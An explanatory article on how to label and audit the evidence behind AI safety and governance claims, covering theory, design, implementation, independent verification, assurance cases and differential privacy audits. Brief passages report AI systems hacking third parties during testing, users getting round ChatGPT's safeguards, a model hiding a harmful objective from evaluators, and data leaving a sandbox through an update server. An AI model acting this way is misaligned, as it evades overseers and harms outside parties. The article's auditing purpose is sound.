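# Evidence stratification in AI governance: separating theory, architecture, implementation and verified claims

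## The four kinds of support a safety claim can have

Evidence stratification means recording whether each safety or governance claim about an AI system rests on a theoretical argument, a design, a working implementation, or a check by someone independent of the builder. Companies that build AI systems make such claims in safety reports, contracts and regulatory filings, and auditors, officials and customers have to decide how far to believe them.

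A developer might test whether a new model can break into computers by running it on an isolated group of machines, then state in its safety report that "the test environment cannot reach the internet". Much depends on whether this claim is true. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) recounts how, in the summer of 2026, the public learned that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked third parties during testing. Four developers could make the same claim on four different grounds.

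### One claim, four grounds

One developer has a proof that treats the network as a graph, with a point for each machine and an arrow from one machine to another wherever the firewall rules let traffic through. The proof starts at the test machine and follows the arrows until it finds no new points. If the internet is not among the points reached, no sequence of permitted steps leads from the test machine to the outside, however clever the program running on it. This covers every attack that obeys the rules, including attacks nobody has thought of. But the proof assumes that the firewall enforces each rule perfectly and that the graph includes every connection, even one through a wireless card someone forgot to remove. Theory supports a claim when a proof, a model or a general scientific argument backs it under stated assumptions, and that support applies to the real network only as far as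 those assumptions hold there.

Another developer has a diagram in which the test machines sit on their own network segment. The segment has no route out, and software updates come from an internal server. A written policy forbids adding a route without approval. Design supports a claim when an architecture, specification or policy would produce the claimed result if people built and followed it as written. It doesn't show that they did, since the diagram would look the same after an engineer opened a temporary route to repair a failed download.

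Implementation supports a claim when there is evidence that the deployed safeguard exists, runs and has the claimed effect. For example, a developer can show the firewall rules and routing tables exported from the machines in use, with the date of export, and the results of a script that tried several hundred outside addresses from a test machine and reached none. This evidence concerns the real network, but it covers only the routes that somebody thought to try, on that day's configuration.

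The last developer called in an outside team. The team got a login on a test machine, read the configuration, chose its own attacks and spent two weeks trying to get out, without success. Independent verification is confirmation by a party separate from the builder, with enough access to have found the claim false. A consultancy that reads only the diagram is separate from the builder, but it could not have discovered the engineer's temporary route, so it has confirmed only the design. A colleague with full access could have discovered the route, but is not separate from the builder.

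Independence concerns who did the checking, while theory, design and implementation concern what there was to check. A claim can therefore have several kinds of support at once. For example, an outside mathematician might check the proof about the graph while nobody checks the machines.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and safety cases

Engineers who build aircraft, railways and weapons have argued for decades about when belief in a system's safety is justified, and they have a settled vocabulary for discussing the question. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025) is a standard statement of that vocabulary.

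In the final draft, a claim is a true-or-false statement about a defined property of a system. It sets limits on the property's value and the uncertainty allowed, and specifies the period and conditions in which the claim applies. "The test environment cannot reach the internet" is therefore incomplete, because it gives neither a period nor conditions. Evidence is the data that an argument refers to in support of the claim, such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations or audits. The argument is the reasoning that connects evidence and assumptions to the claim. The script's log of failed connections is evidence. Inferring from several hundred failed attempts that every attempt would fail is argument, and it needs a reason, for example that the attempts covered every kind of traffic the machine can send.

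ISO/IEC/IEEE also borrow the distinction between valid and sound arguments from logic. An argument is valid if the truth of its premises would guarantee the truth of its conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The proof about the graph is valid, but it gives a sound argument about the real test environment only if the real network matches the graph. Mathematics can't establish that match, so someone has to inspect the machines.

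In the same vocabulary, assurance means the grounds for justified confidence in a claim. People also use the word for the work of producing those grounds, as in "assurance team". An assurance case is the document that sets out the claim, the argument and the evidence together, and when the claim is that a system is safe, it is usually called a safety case. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, takes its definition from the defence standard Def Stan 00-056, where a safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A safety case therefore applies to a particular use and setting. For example, a test environment that is safe enough for a model that writes poetry may not be safe enough for one that finds software vulnerabilities. *MASSC Issue 3*, the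 UK military's manual for air systems, also builds its worked example from a claim, an argument and evidence.

Verification and validation are also easy to confuse because they sound alike. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, defines verification as confirming, through objective evidence, that a system fulfils its specified requirements. SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)* defines validation as confirming, in the same way, that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use.

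The test environment could meet its specification even if the specification is wrong for its use. Suppose the specification reads, "test machines may contact no outside address except through the internal update server." The team confirms that the machines comply in every respect, so verification succeeds. But the rule was meant to keep a model under test away from other people's computers, and the update server passes requests on to outside servers. A model could send data out by asking for an update with a carefully chosen name.

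"Verified" also means less than most readers suppose. According to one definition in SEBoK, from a project-management body, verification is often an internal process. An engineer who writes "we verified the isolation" may be using the word correctly even if only the builder's own staff compared the product with the builder's own specification. In the phrase "independently verified", readers therefore learn more from "independently" than from "verified".

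### What goes wrong when the kinds run together

The most common mistake is to read an intention as a result. Mondaq's *The Difference Between An AI Control And A Description Of One* starts from a sentence found in many AI policies and contracts: "AI generated outputs shall be subject to human review." The sentence may be accurate, but it doesn't specify who the reviewer is, how long they have, whether they understand the system, or whether they can reject an output without penalty. The article distinguishes between the stated control (a control is any measure meant to reduce a risk), the mechanism that makes it operate, and the evidence that it did operate. A reader who sees only the stated control and concludes that people catch the system's errors has overrated the claim, even if nothing in the policy is false.

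Numbers make it easier to mistake one kind of support for another. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) merges 154 obligations from the EU AI Act, an international standard and a US framework into 12 controls for AI in road traffic, with 20 documents as evidence. Butt and colleagues used software to follow every link between obligations, controls and documents in both directions, and it reported 100% traceability. They separate internal verification, which checks that the catalogue is consistent with itself, from scenario demonstration, which checks whether its properties hold across four deployments they invented, and from external validation by practitioners, which they had not carried out. The 100% is a result of internal verification. It shows that no link is broken, but it sounds like compliance when quoted alone, and it has no bearing on whether an expert would agree that the right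 obligations are linked to the right controls. Butt and colleagues consider confusing these levels the most common way of overstating what work on governance frameworks has shown.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, imagine two hospitals that deploy the same diagnostic model and see the same 94% accuracy. Hospital A introduced the model in a randomised rollout, records each time a clinician overrides it, monitors it for drift and keeps records that an outsider could check. Hospital B let clinicians use it as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. Srivastava and Sah write Conf(D | E) for the confidence, between 0 and 1, that the evidence E warrants in a decision D. They hold that an organisation should take the decision only if Conf(D | E) > τ(D), where τ(D) is a threshold that the organisation sets beforehand and that rises with how serious an error would be. Hospital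 A may therefore have enough evidence to meet the threshold for deployment while Hospital B does not.

The hospitals are hypothetical, and the paper does not specify how to calculate Conf, so an auditor cannot apply the formula directly. The example does show that confidence depends on the evidence someone holds about a system, and that two organisations can report identical performance when only one of them can defend its decision.

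An auditor checks the claim "the test environment cannot reach the internet" differently depending on what supports it. If the claim rests on a proof, the auditor tests the assumptions. If it rests on a diagram, the auditor compares the diagram with the machines. If it rests on the developer's test results, the auditor asks what the script left out and whether the configuration has changed since. If it rests on an outside report, the auditor asks what access the evaluators had. An auditor given only the claim does not know which of these checks to plan for, and is likely to waste effort on the wrong one or, worse, treat a diagram as a test result.

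New laws are making this confusion more harmful. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law also empowers government bodies to verify what the companies claim. Officials cannot check a disclosure without knowing what kind of support it offers. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, argues that governance instruments now ask for reviewable evidence of properties that current verification practice is not built to establish, such as the absence of hidden objectives. The paper bases this on a reading of seven laws and policy documents and does not present it as a measured trend. If that reading is right, some legal duties invite companies to offer design documents and test reports as proof of properties that neither can prove.

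### An old practice under a new name

Most parts of the fourfold scheme are old. Financial auditors, as Mondaq notes, have long separated a control's design, its implementation and its operating effectiveness (whether it worked in practice over a period). Suppose a company requires two signatures on large payments. An auditor can ask whether the rule would prevent fraud if everyone followed it, whether the payment software enforces the second signature, and whether the year's large payments carry two. The scheme puts both implementation and operating effectiveness under support by implementation, so a financial auditor will want to split that heading.

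Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, the vendor states its security claims and a separate laboratory checks the product against them. At the highest assurance level, the vendor must also provide a formal mathematical treatment of the design, so the scheme combines theory with outside checking.

Aviation has the strictest account of what evidence must do. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes DO-178C, the standard for certifying aircraft software. Under DO-178C, evidence must support the specific objective for which the applicant cites it and survive review by someone other than the person who produced it. The more catastrophic a failure could be, the stricter the requirement for independence. This approach only partly transfers to AI, because DO-178C relies on tracing each requirement through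 the design to particular lines of code and to tests, and nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights in a neural network. Zietsman quotes an aviation report that describes the link between requirements and implementation in such systems as "statistical rather than deterministic". A design document can therefore be good evidence about a firewall around a model but much weaker evidence about how the model itself will behave.

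"Evidence stratification" is a recent and unsettled label, and no published standard appears to set out all four kinds of support under these names. The four-part scheme combines the older traditions with scattered recent proposals, most of them preprints, that make similar distinctions in different ways. *SoulAuth* (2026), on a system for managing the identities of people and AI agents, links architectural claim, implementation, verification evidence and public artefact in sequence, all tied to one fixed version of the software. *ResearchLoop* (2026) keeps a ledger of claims so that a design claim, such as "the protocol records a fingerprint of each file", is not mistaken for one that needs an experiment, such as "recording fingerprints makes research more reproducible". *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) sorts its claims by hand. It claims an architecture, a reference implementation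 and a benchmark of 11 cases, and disclaims legal sufficiency for any regulated use.

*BeTaL-GBI* (2026) has the most thorough record of claims in the group. It lists 99 claims from the description of an AI architecture and assigns each an evidence class: 51 are "measured", 16 "reproduced" and 22 "structural", with the rest spread over four smaller classes. Of the 96 testable claims, 95 passed, and the register's rules forbid reporting an out-of-scope claim as met. However, the classes show how a claim was checked but not who checked it, which a sceptical outsider would ask first.

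Labels also change over time. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for recording individual decisions by AI systems, originally named its levels Core, Verified and Trusted. Verified accepted a type of code that anyone holding a shared secret key can produce, so a valid code could not prove to an outsider which key-holder had made the record. The current version requires proper digital signatures, renames the upper levels Authenticated and Witnessed, and states that no level guarantees the truth of a record's contents. The change is sensible, but "Verified" in documents from the earlier period still refers to the weaker check. Hillier (2026), in *AI Governance Verified*, instead uses Documented, Operational and Adversarial. His text is an Internet-Draft from the company Certisyn that expires in February 2027, and no standards body has adopted it.

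Many of these schemes rank evidence from lower to higher, and some have "ladder" in their titles. *The Evidence Ladder* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, criticizes agencies in welfare, policing and employment for trusting AI systems because of benchmark scores and polished demonstrations. The AI Assurance Levels, a proposed scale for outside audits, also run from lower to higher. The four kinds of support are harder to rank, with theory lowest and independent verification highest, because the proof about the graph covers attacks that no tester tried, and an outside team with two weeks and a login may miss what the proof would have caught. Whether a claim with a "higher" kind of support always deserves more belief than one with a "lower" kind depends on how an auditor combines different kinds of evidence into a single verdict.

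## Writing a claim so that its support can be checked

Auditors can weigh the evidence for a claim only if the claim is precise enough for evidence to count against it. A writer can make a vague sentence that precise in five steps: splitting it into single claims, adding the missing details, listing the assumptions, stating what would refute each claim, and labeling the support. The label comes last because readers can apply a label on a vague sentence to whichever interpretation they prefer.

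### One sentence, taken apart

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes the AAM/5C model for large companies that want AI agents (systems that take actions as well as producing text) to run parts of their computer systems. Goujon, an engineer at IBM in France, takes as his guiding principle that "every act executed autonomously must be explicitly authorized, continuously audited and reversible". A company that adopted the model might well copy that sentence into its own safety framework.

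As written, the sentence cannot be false, because "must be" states a rule, and breaking a rule doesn't make it false. To make a claim, the company has to say that something is true. Suppose an online shop lets agents change the prices in its catalogue. The rule then becomes three claims: every price change was authorised, every price change was audited, and staff can reverse every price change. Any one of these can be false while the others are true. The shop might keep a complete log of changes that nobody authorised. Staff might restore an old price in seconds but be unable to undo the 300 orders placed at the wrong one. "Audited" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that software recorded each change or that someone read the records.

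The authorisation claim still lacks particulars. It needs a property, a system version, a population (the set of cases it covers), conditions, a threshold and a period. With those added, it might read:

> From 1 to 30 September 2026, including sale days, every price change that release 4.2 of the pricing agent made in the live catalogue had an authorisation that was in force and covered that change.

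The property is that an authorisation covering the change is in force, and "every" sets the threshold at zero exceptions. Readers can now see that the population excludes changes by employees and changes in the test catalogue.

A number can change a great deal with the population it is measured over. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (Creadore and Woakz, 2026) audits the records of Praxa, an AI agent system with which Creadore is affiliated. In a pilot on a single conversation, Praxa condensed the history, which reduced the input to the next model call by 94.39%. But the condensing took a call of its own, and the saving across both calls was 46.54%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "cuts input by 94%" cannot tell which calls the figure covers.

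The threshold has to be set before the test, or the person who sets it can pick one that the results already meet. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, counts a claim about a rate as supported only if the upper confidence bound on the measured rate (roughly, the highest rate consistent with the data) is at or below a threshold set in advance. Showing that a rate meets a stricter threshold takes many more trials.

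Listing the assumptions often shows that the claim is wider than its support. In Goujon's model, a software gate admits an act only if it has a verified token or permit. He shows that every admitted act carries one, provided that a correctly working gate stands on every path by which an agent can act, the cryptographic keys are intact, and the agent executes exactly the act that the gate verified. This result covers only admitted acts, whereas the sentence in the framework is about every act. If an agent can also change prices through a forgotten import script, those changes never reach the gate, and the proof does not cover them. Each assumption therefore needs its own evidence.

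An auditor can refute the authorisation claim by finding one price change made without an authorisation in force. The search has to start from the catalogue's price history and work back to the authorisations, because a change that bypassed the gate left no entry in the gate's log. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, analyses what the records must contain for such a search to work. A bare log shows that an agent used a permission and when. Whether the permission was valid at that moment depends on who granted it, what it covered and whether anyone had revoked it, so a record that lacks those links can neither confirm nor refute the claim. Janssen argues this from four constructed cases and has designed, but not yet run, an experiment with expert panels to test it.

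If nobody can describe an observation that would refute a claim, the claim needs rewording before anyone labels it.

Once separated, the claims get different labels. Theory supports the claim that every admitted change carries a verified authorisation, as long as the assumptions hold. Design supports the wider claim about every change, if the shop's architecture gives agents no other route to the catalogue. To support the wider claim by implementation as well, the shop must compare September's price history with the authorisations. Goujon's book is conceptual, so it offers no such evidence. It lists the absence of acts outside the log or the authorisation path among its targets.

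### How assurance notations record status

Safety engineers often draw their arguments as diagrams. The claims-arguments-evidence notation, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, links the three elements of an assurance case, so readers can see when a claim has no support attached. But a box labelled "authorisation gate" might stand for a diagram, a configuration file or a test report. Lee and colleagues also warn that organisations use the same words for different claims, so one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's.

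Goal Structuring Notation has more kinds of element. *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (2019) lists claims, strategies for arguing them, context, assumptions, justifications and evidence. Because assumptions have their own element, an engineer can mark "the cryptographic keys are intact" as an assumption so that readers do not mistake it for an established fact.

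The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) specifies what software should store about an assurance case, so that different tools can exchange cases. The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that publishes software standards, issued it to address limitations of the graphical notations, according to *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on engineering with assurance cases. Every claim in SACM carries one of six declarations of its status. The examples in the table come from the invented shop.

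| Declaration | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| asserted | The author puts the claim forward and owes an argument for it | Every September price change carried a valid authorisation |
| needsSupport | The author acknowledges that the claim still needs evidence or argument | Staff can reverse any price change within an hour |
| assumed | The author deliberately offers no support | The cryptographic keys are intact |
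| axiomatic | The author treats the claim as true without further support | An expired authorisation is not in force |
| defeated | Contrary evidence has overturned the claim | A gate stands on every path to the catalogue (an engineer has since found the import script) |
| asCited | The claim rests on another claim that it cites | The server clocks are accurate (citing the cloud provider's own assurance case) |

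SACM applies the same declarations to the links between claims, because it treats those links as open to dispute too. For example, an auditor may accept that the gate's log shows no unauthorised change but reject the inference that none took place.

OMG's texts differ slightly on what defeats a claim. One allows counter-evidence or a counter-argument, while another mentions only counter-evidence. The illustration in OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.3* also shows counter-evidence overturning a claim. An organisation that uses "defeated" should therefore decide whether a good counter-argument is enough without counter-evidence. The specification is still changing. OMG's *SACM* page lists version 2.3, from October 2023, as formal and version 2.4, from September 2026, as a beta.

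None of the six declarations distinguishes a proof from a diagram or a test, or records who did the checking. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.2*, warns that a represented argument need not be complete, valid or correct, and does not cover whether another party accepts it. However, it lets users attach extra labelled values to any element, so an organisation could add "kind of support" and "checked by" to every claim and still follow the specification.

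### Labelling schemes proposed in 2026

Several preprints from 2026 propose labels for the kind or strength of evidence, but no standards body appears to have adopted any of them.

Goujon uses four marks in AAM/5C. A property is "theoretically guaranteed by construction" if it follows from the structure of the architecture under stated assumptions. A "reasoned heuristic" rests on analogy or reasoning without formal proof, a "design target" is a number that someone hopes to reach, and an "empirically measured" value comes from a documented pilot. The scheme is most useful for separating targets from measurements. Goujon's summary includes two design targets, "remediation time under one minute" and "proactive incident avoidance above 85%", that a hurried reader would take for results. He states that no value in the book is empirically measured.

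The scheme's "guaranteed" mark combines theory and design, because the guarantee comes from reasoning about the architecture as designed. Only two statements in the book have that mark. The scheme has no mark for a safeguard that someone has built but not yet measured, and its "empirically measured" mark does not show whether the builder or an outsider did the measuring.

Srivastava's R-BED gives each claim one of four statuses: supported (within stated limits), refuted, unresolved or not applicable. It records the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision to deploy separately, so a passed test does not automatically change a claim's status and a supported claim does not automatically authorise deployment. "Unresolved" applies both to a claim that nobody has tested and to one with a good test result whose upper bound lies just above the limit, although an auditor would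 treat the two very differently. "Supported" is also broad, since the evidence might be a formal analysis or an adversarial test.

R-BED partly makes up for this with a separate scale for safeguards. A control is "present" if it exists and someone has recorded it, "designed" if a review has found that the model cannot get around it, "observed" if it met preset thresholds under challenge, and "verified" if an independent party has confirmed the effectiveness evidence. The last three levels resemble support by design, support by implementation and independent verification, while theory has no level of its own. A control that misses its threshold stays at "designed" even after testing. Srivastava also gives a strict rule for human review, a control that Mondaq found was often described but seldom specified. If the reviewer cannot block or reverse the system's action, the claim of human oversight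 is refuted. He presents the framework as a specification and leaves others to test seven hypotheses about its benefits.

Butt and colleagues' table of three evidence levels has a column for what each level cannot support, which is rare and useful. Scenario demonstration, for example, cannot support a claim that the framework would satisfy an auditor. No road or transport operator supplied data for their scenarios or reviewed them. External validation, the level they did not reach, combines experts judging whether the mappings are right, practitioners auditing with the tool, and use in a working transport programme. A framework could succeed at one of these and fail at another, so "externally validated" would need a further label specifying which was done.

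*ResearchLoop*, whose ledger separates design claims from experimental ones, also uses an evidence contract to tie each class of claim to the evidence that can support it. A specification or a ledger entry can support a claim about what a protocol requires. A claim that something happened needs run reports or similar records. A claim that a method works needs controlled runs, fixed baselines, metrics defined beforehand and an audit. A quick test that the software runs is not evidence for any result. Such contracts would prevent the common mistake in safety documents of citing a policy as evidence that people follow it.

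*ResearchLoop* checks its contracts mechanically, by confirming that a required file exists, that it has the expected content, or that its digital fingerprint is correct. A poorly designed experiment would pass if all its files were in place. A contract shows whether the right type of evidence is present, but someone still has to judge its quality.

### How labels go wrong

A default label can look the same as one the author chose. In SACM, the default is "asserted". According to *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019), this means that the author makes the claim and that evidence supports it. Under OMG's weaker wording, a supporting argument is expected, but the claim may belong to an incomplete structure. A reader who sees "asserted" therefore cannot tell whether the author has evidence, plans to collect some or left the default unchanged. Goujon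 treats any unmarked number of his own as a design target. This default is safer because forgetting to mark a number understates the evidence for it, whereas forgetting to change SACM's default may overstate the evidence for a claim.

Labels also go out of date. The September result becomes a weaker reason to trust the pricing agent as the shop changes the agent, its permissions or the catalogue software. In R-BED, each piece of evidence lists the components it depends on and how critical each one is. A major update to the model invalidates evidence that depends critically on the model, and the claim returns to "unresolved", while evidence that does not involve the model stays in force. If a record lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch triggers a retest. The default rules do not account for many small patches adding up to a large change, and Srivastava leaves each organisation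 to set a limit.

A correct label can still mislead. Praxa's developers tested how their system chooses tools on 139 cases, and 27 failed. Their report lists zero gating failures, meaning failures that would stop a change at the development gate, because the developers had classed all 27 as known gaps and exempted them. The label is true under their policy, but most readers would expect it to mean that no cases failed. Creadore and Woakz were able to find this because the report included the individual counts.

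Even careful authors can have trouble grading their own claims. Janssen's appendix lists 33 claims from his own argument, with each claim's type, how much the thesis depends on it and a grade from A to E. He reserves D for conjectures and "proof-of-absence", yet he gives a C, meaning a defensible inference, to the claim that no current governance framework on its own produces a record that meets his criterion. That is a claim of absence, and he marks it as critical to the thesis. An outside grader might well have given it a D. Janssen also says that finding one framework in current use that does produce such a record would refute the claim, so a reader can check it by looking for one, whatever its grade.

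*ResearchLoop* reports a test on 16 research tasks, with three runs of each. A script classified each claim in the agents' reports as supported or unsupported, according to whether a trace of evidence was present. The share of unsupported claims was 8.43 percentage points lower than with an ordinary research prompt. But the protocol tells agents to tie claims to evidence, so the script partly measured whether they had followed instructions, and the developers did not use human judges for these figures. The difference was also not statistically significant by the usual standard in a task-by-task comparison (p = 0.081). The developers' ledger lists the claim "ResearchLoop reduces unsupported claims" as valid only within the scope of the automated audit. That qualification is accurate, but it is likely to be lost when others quote the claim.

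### A claim register

A claim register keeps the wording, the evidence and the qualifications together. One field in the register below pairs each claim that the evidence permits with a stronger one that it does not, an idea from Li's *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026). For example, a formal checker may show that a program meets its stated constraints without showing that the program explains anything about the world. Writing down the stronger claim makes it harder for readers to mistake it for the supported one. The expiry date and the list of dependencies follow R-BED, and the refutation condition follows Janssen. The register is a synthesis of these sources, and nobody has tested whether it improves audits.

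A register would normally have one row per claim. This one is turned on its side to fit the page, and the last column is a completed entry for the shop's authorisation claim, with invented figures. Without that column, the table is the blank form.

| Field | What to write | Completed example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One true-or-false sentence with property, version, population, conditions, threshold and period | From 1 to 30 September 2026, sale days included, every price change by release 4.2 of the pricing agent in the live catalogue carried an authorisation that was in force and covered it |
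| Assumptions | Whatever has to be true for the evidence to count, with a separate row for any that matters | The price history is complete; the cryptographic keys are intact |
| Refuted by | An observation, and where to look for it | One change in the price history without a matching authorisation in force |
| Support by theory | The proof or model and what it covers | Proof that every change the gate admits carries a verified authorisation |
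| Support by design | The document and its version | Network diagram, version 7, with no other route for agents |
| Support by implementation | The evidence, its date and the result | Comparison of price history with authorisations on 2 October 2026: 41,208 changes, 41,208 matches |
| Independent verification | Who checked, with what access | None |
| Producer of the evidence | The team and its relation to the builder | The team that built the pricing agent |
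| Does not show | The stronger claim that a reader might infer | That the authorisations were sensible, or that staff can reverse a change |
| Status | Supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable | Supported for September 2026 only, on the builder's own evidence |
| Depends on | Components whose change would weaken the evidence | Agent release, gate rules, catalogue software, import scripts |
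| Expiry | A date, or an earlier event | 31 October 2026, or the next change to a listed component |
| Owner | The person who must revisit the row | Head of pricing systems |

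## Checking claims supported by theory

The shop's register has one entry under support by theory, a proof that every price change the gate admits carries a verified authorisation. The proof covers every change the gate could admit, including those no agent has attempted yet, so an auditor can't check it by going through September's price history again.

Behavioural tests can miss failures, and some properties they cannot detect at all. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that a model that hides a harmful objective during evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so more tests of the same sort cannot distinguish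 them.

A proof avoids these limits only for the mathematical object it describes. An auditor therefore has to find out what the proof assumes, which object it describes, and whether the deployed system matches that object. Some proofs assume, for example, that two safeguards fail independently. The proof about the shop's gate concerns the gate as specified, but the deployed gate is a program on a rented server, and it might be an old release or skip the check when the token service is slow. The steps of the proof also need checking, but this can be easier, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof written in a formal language.

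### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a good case to follow through in full, because it has an exact definition, many proofs, widely used software and a way of catching software that falls short. The idea is to add random noise to whatever an organisation computes from personal records, whether a statistic or a trained model, so that outsiders can learn little about any one person. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and every set A of possible outputs,

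P[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ A] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome. At ε = 0.21, the factor e^ε is about 1.23, so including one person's record can make any outcome at most about 23% more likely. At ε = 2.79, the factor is about 16. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance for rare outcomes that exceed the limit set by ε. Because the definition covers every set of outputs, the guarantee holds against every attack on the output.

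To reach a chosen ε, a designer has to know the calculation's sensitivity, the most that one record can change its result. For a count of patients with diabetes, the sensitivity is 1, since adding a patient raises the count by at most 1. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak) with scale 1/ε then gives the guarantee with δ = 0. If the designer underestimates the sensitivity, the noise is too small and the proof no longer applies to the program.

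### Auditing epsilon with an attack

*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) contrasts proofs of differential privacy, which give an upper bound on ε, with audits, which give a lower bound. The auditor picks a record and has the software train some models with it and others without it. An attack then guesses, for each model, whether the record was in the training data. The attack's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of "yes" guesses among models trained with the record, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of "yes" guesses among models trained without it.

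The bound comes straight from the definition. Let A be the set of models for which the attack guesses "yes". Then the TPR is the probability of A with the record, and the FPR is the probability of A without it, so any (ε, δ)-differentially private procedure must satisfy TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. Rearranged, this gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

An attack that does better than the claimed ε allows has refuted the claim.

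In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested the privacy claim for Backpropagation Clipping, a published method for training neural networks privately. Its developers reported 98.9% accuracy at recognising handwritten digits with ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a 30-fold improvement on the previous state of the art. Tramèr and colleagues took one image, gave it the wrong label, put a checkerboard pattern in its corner and added it to the 60,000 training images. They trained 100,000 models with the extra image and 100,000 without it. Their attack guessed that a model had been trained with the image if the model's loss on it, a measure of how badly the model fits it, was below 2.64.

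| | False positives per 100,000 models | True positives per 100,000 models | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 174 | 4,922 | about 3.34 |
| After allowing for chance | at most 274 | at least 4,491 | more than 2.79 |
| Allowed by the claim at the same FPR | 174 | at most about 216 | 0.21 |

The second row is the one that matters. An attack that guesses "yes" once, correctly, has an observed false positive rate of zero and so an infinite estimate of ε, which two more trials could overturn. Tramèr and colleagues therefore used confidence intervals to find the lowest plausible true positive rate and the highest plausible false positive rate, and put those into the formula. They also chose the image and the threshold using separate models, which they then discarded, so that a lucky choice could not inflate the result. They could say with near certainty that the true ε was above 2.79, more than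 ten times the claimed 0.21. Training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

The cause was a mistake about the order of two operations. The training software averages the loss over a batch of 4,096 images, which divides each image's contribution by 4,096. The method also clips each contribution to a fixed maximum size. The code calculated the noise as if clipping came before the division, which would limit each image's contribution to the maximum divided by 4,096. Clipping actually came after the division, so one image could contribute the full maximum, and the noise was too small by a factor of 4,096. The developers accepted the finding and raised the noise to match the theory, but the extra noise lowers accuracy considerably, so the claim of 98.9% accuracy at ε = 0.21 no longer holds.

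An auditor who can read the code can find this error without training 200,000 models, by checking that the total gradient of a batch (the update computed from the batch) is never larger than the batch size times the claimed sensitivity. Tramèr and colleagues found that the original code failed this test.

A failed attack would have shown much less, because the guarantee covers every possible record and the audit tested only one. A low audited ε may mean that the software is private or that the attack was weak. So an audit can refute a claim of differential privacy but can't replace the proof.

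Auditors should also ask how a reported "empirical epsilon" was calculated. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) describes an auditing tool with two methods, one of which calculates the upper end of a 95% confidence interval at each threshold tried and reports the highest. That figure is reasonable for a team that wants early warning of a leak, but it cannot refute a claimed ε as the 2.79 figure did, because the true value may well be lower.

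Computation used to be the main obstacle to auditing differential privacy. Earlier work had to train a model thousands of times to get a useful lower bound on ε, according to *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023). *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) introduced a method that plants many test records in a single run and counts how many the attacker classifies correctly. In one example, 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510 give a lower bound of 2.675 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The bound depends heavily on the number of guesses, so a low bound from a single run is weak evidence that the software is private.

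### Faults in privacy software

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 violations in an audit of 12 open-source privacy libraries, so the batch-size mistake was not an isolated case. The audit tool runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a dataset that differs in one record, with the same random numbers, and substitutes the recorded outputs at those steps. Everything outside the noisy steps should then be identical, so any difference means that private data has leaked into code that should not depend on it. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noisy step differ between the two runs by more than the declared sensitivity. For example, if a program doubles a count of records but declares a sensitivity of 1, one extra record changes the input by 2 and exposes the error.

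Most of the faults were simple mistakes like this. A data generator from the company MOSTLY AI could apply two noisy steps to the same column and count the privacy loss from only one, so the true loss could be 2ε when the tool reported ε. In the Private-PGM library, one algorithm used too small a sensitivity. The original research code had the correct value, 4, so someone seems to have introduced the mistake when moving the code into the library. One fault, in SmartNoise SQL, made the software overstate the privacy loss, which does not put anyone's privacy at risk.

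A fault in Opacus, a library for training neural networks with differential privacy, shows why it matters which object a proof is about. Differential privacy proofs compare datasets that "differ in one record", which commonly means either that one dataset has an extra record or that both are the same size and one record has changed. Opacus uses the size of the dataset to set up training. This is harmless under the second meaning, where the size is public. Under the first, which the library's own sampling method assumes, the size is private and using it leaks information, though the leak matters mainly for small datasets. Because the two meanings differ, two products advertised with the same privacy parameter ε could offer different guarantees.

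Cebere and colleagues stopped each audit at the first bug, so there may be more bugs than they counted. They found no bugs in several libraries, including OpenDP and Jax Privacy, but they state that this holds only for the datasets and execution paths they tried.

Developers can narrow the gap between proof and program in other ways. Libraries such as OpenDP let programmers combine only vetted operations and track the sensitivity automatically, but a company with an existing data system may have to rewrite much of it to use them. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, can show that software ran a given algorithm without revealing the data, but they do not show that the algorithm is private. If the algorithm's description contained the batch-size mistake, the proof would still pass verification.

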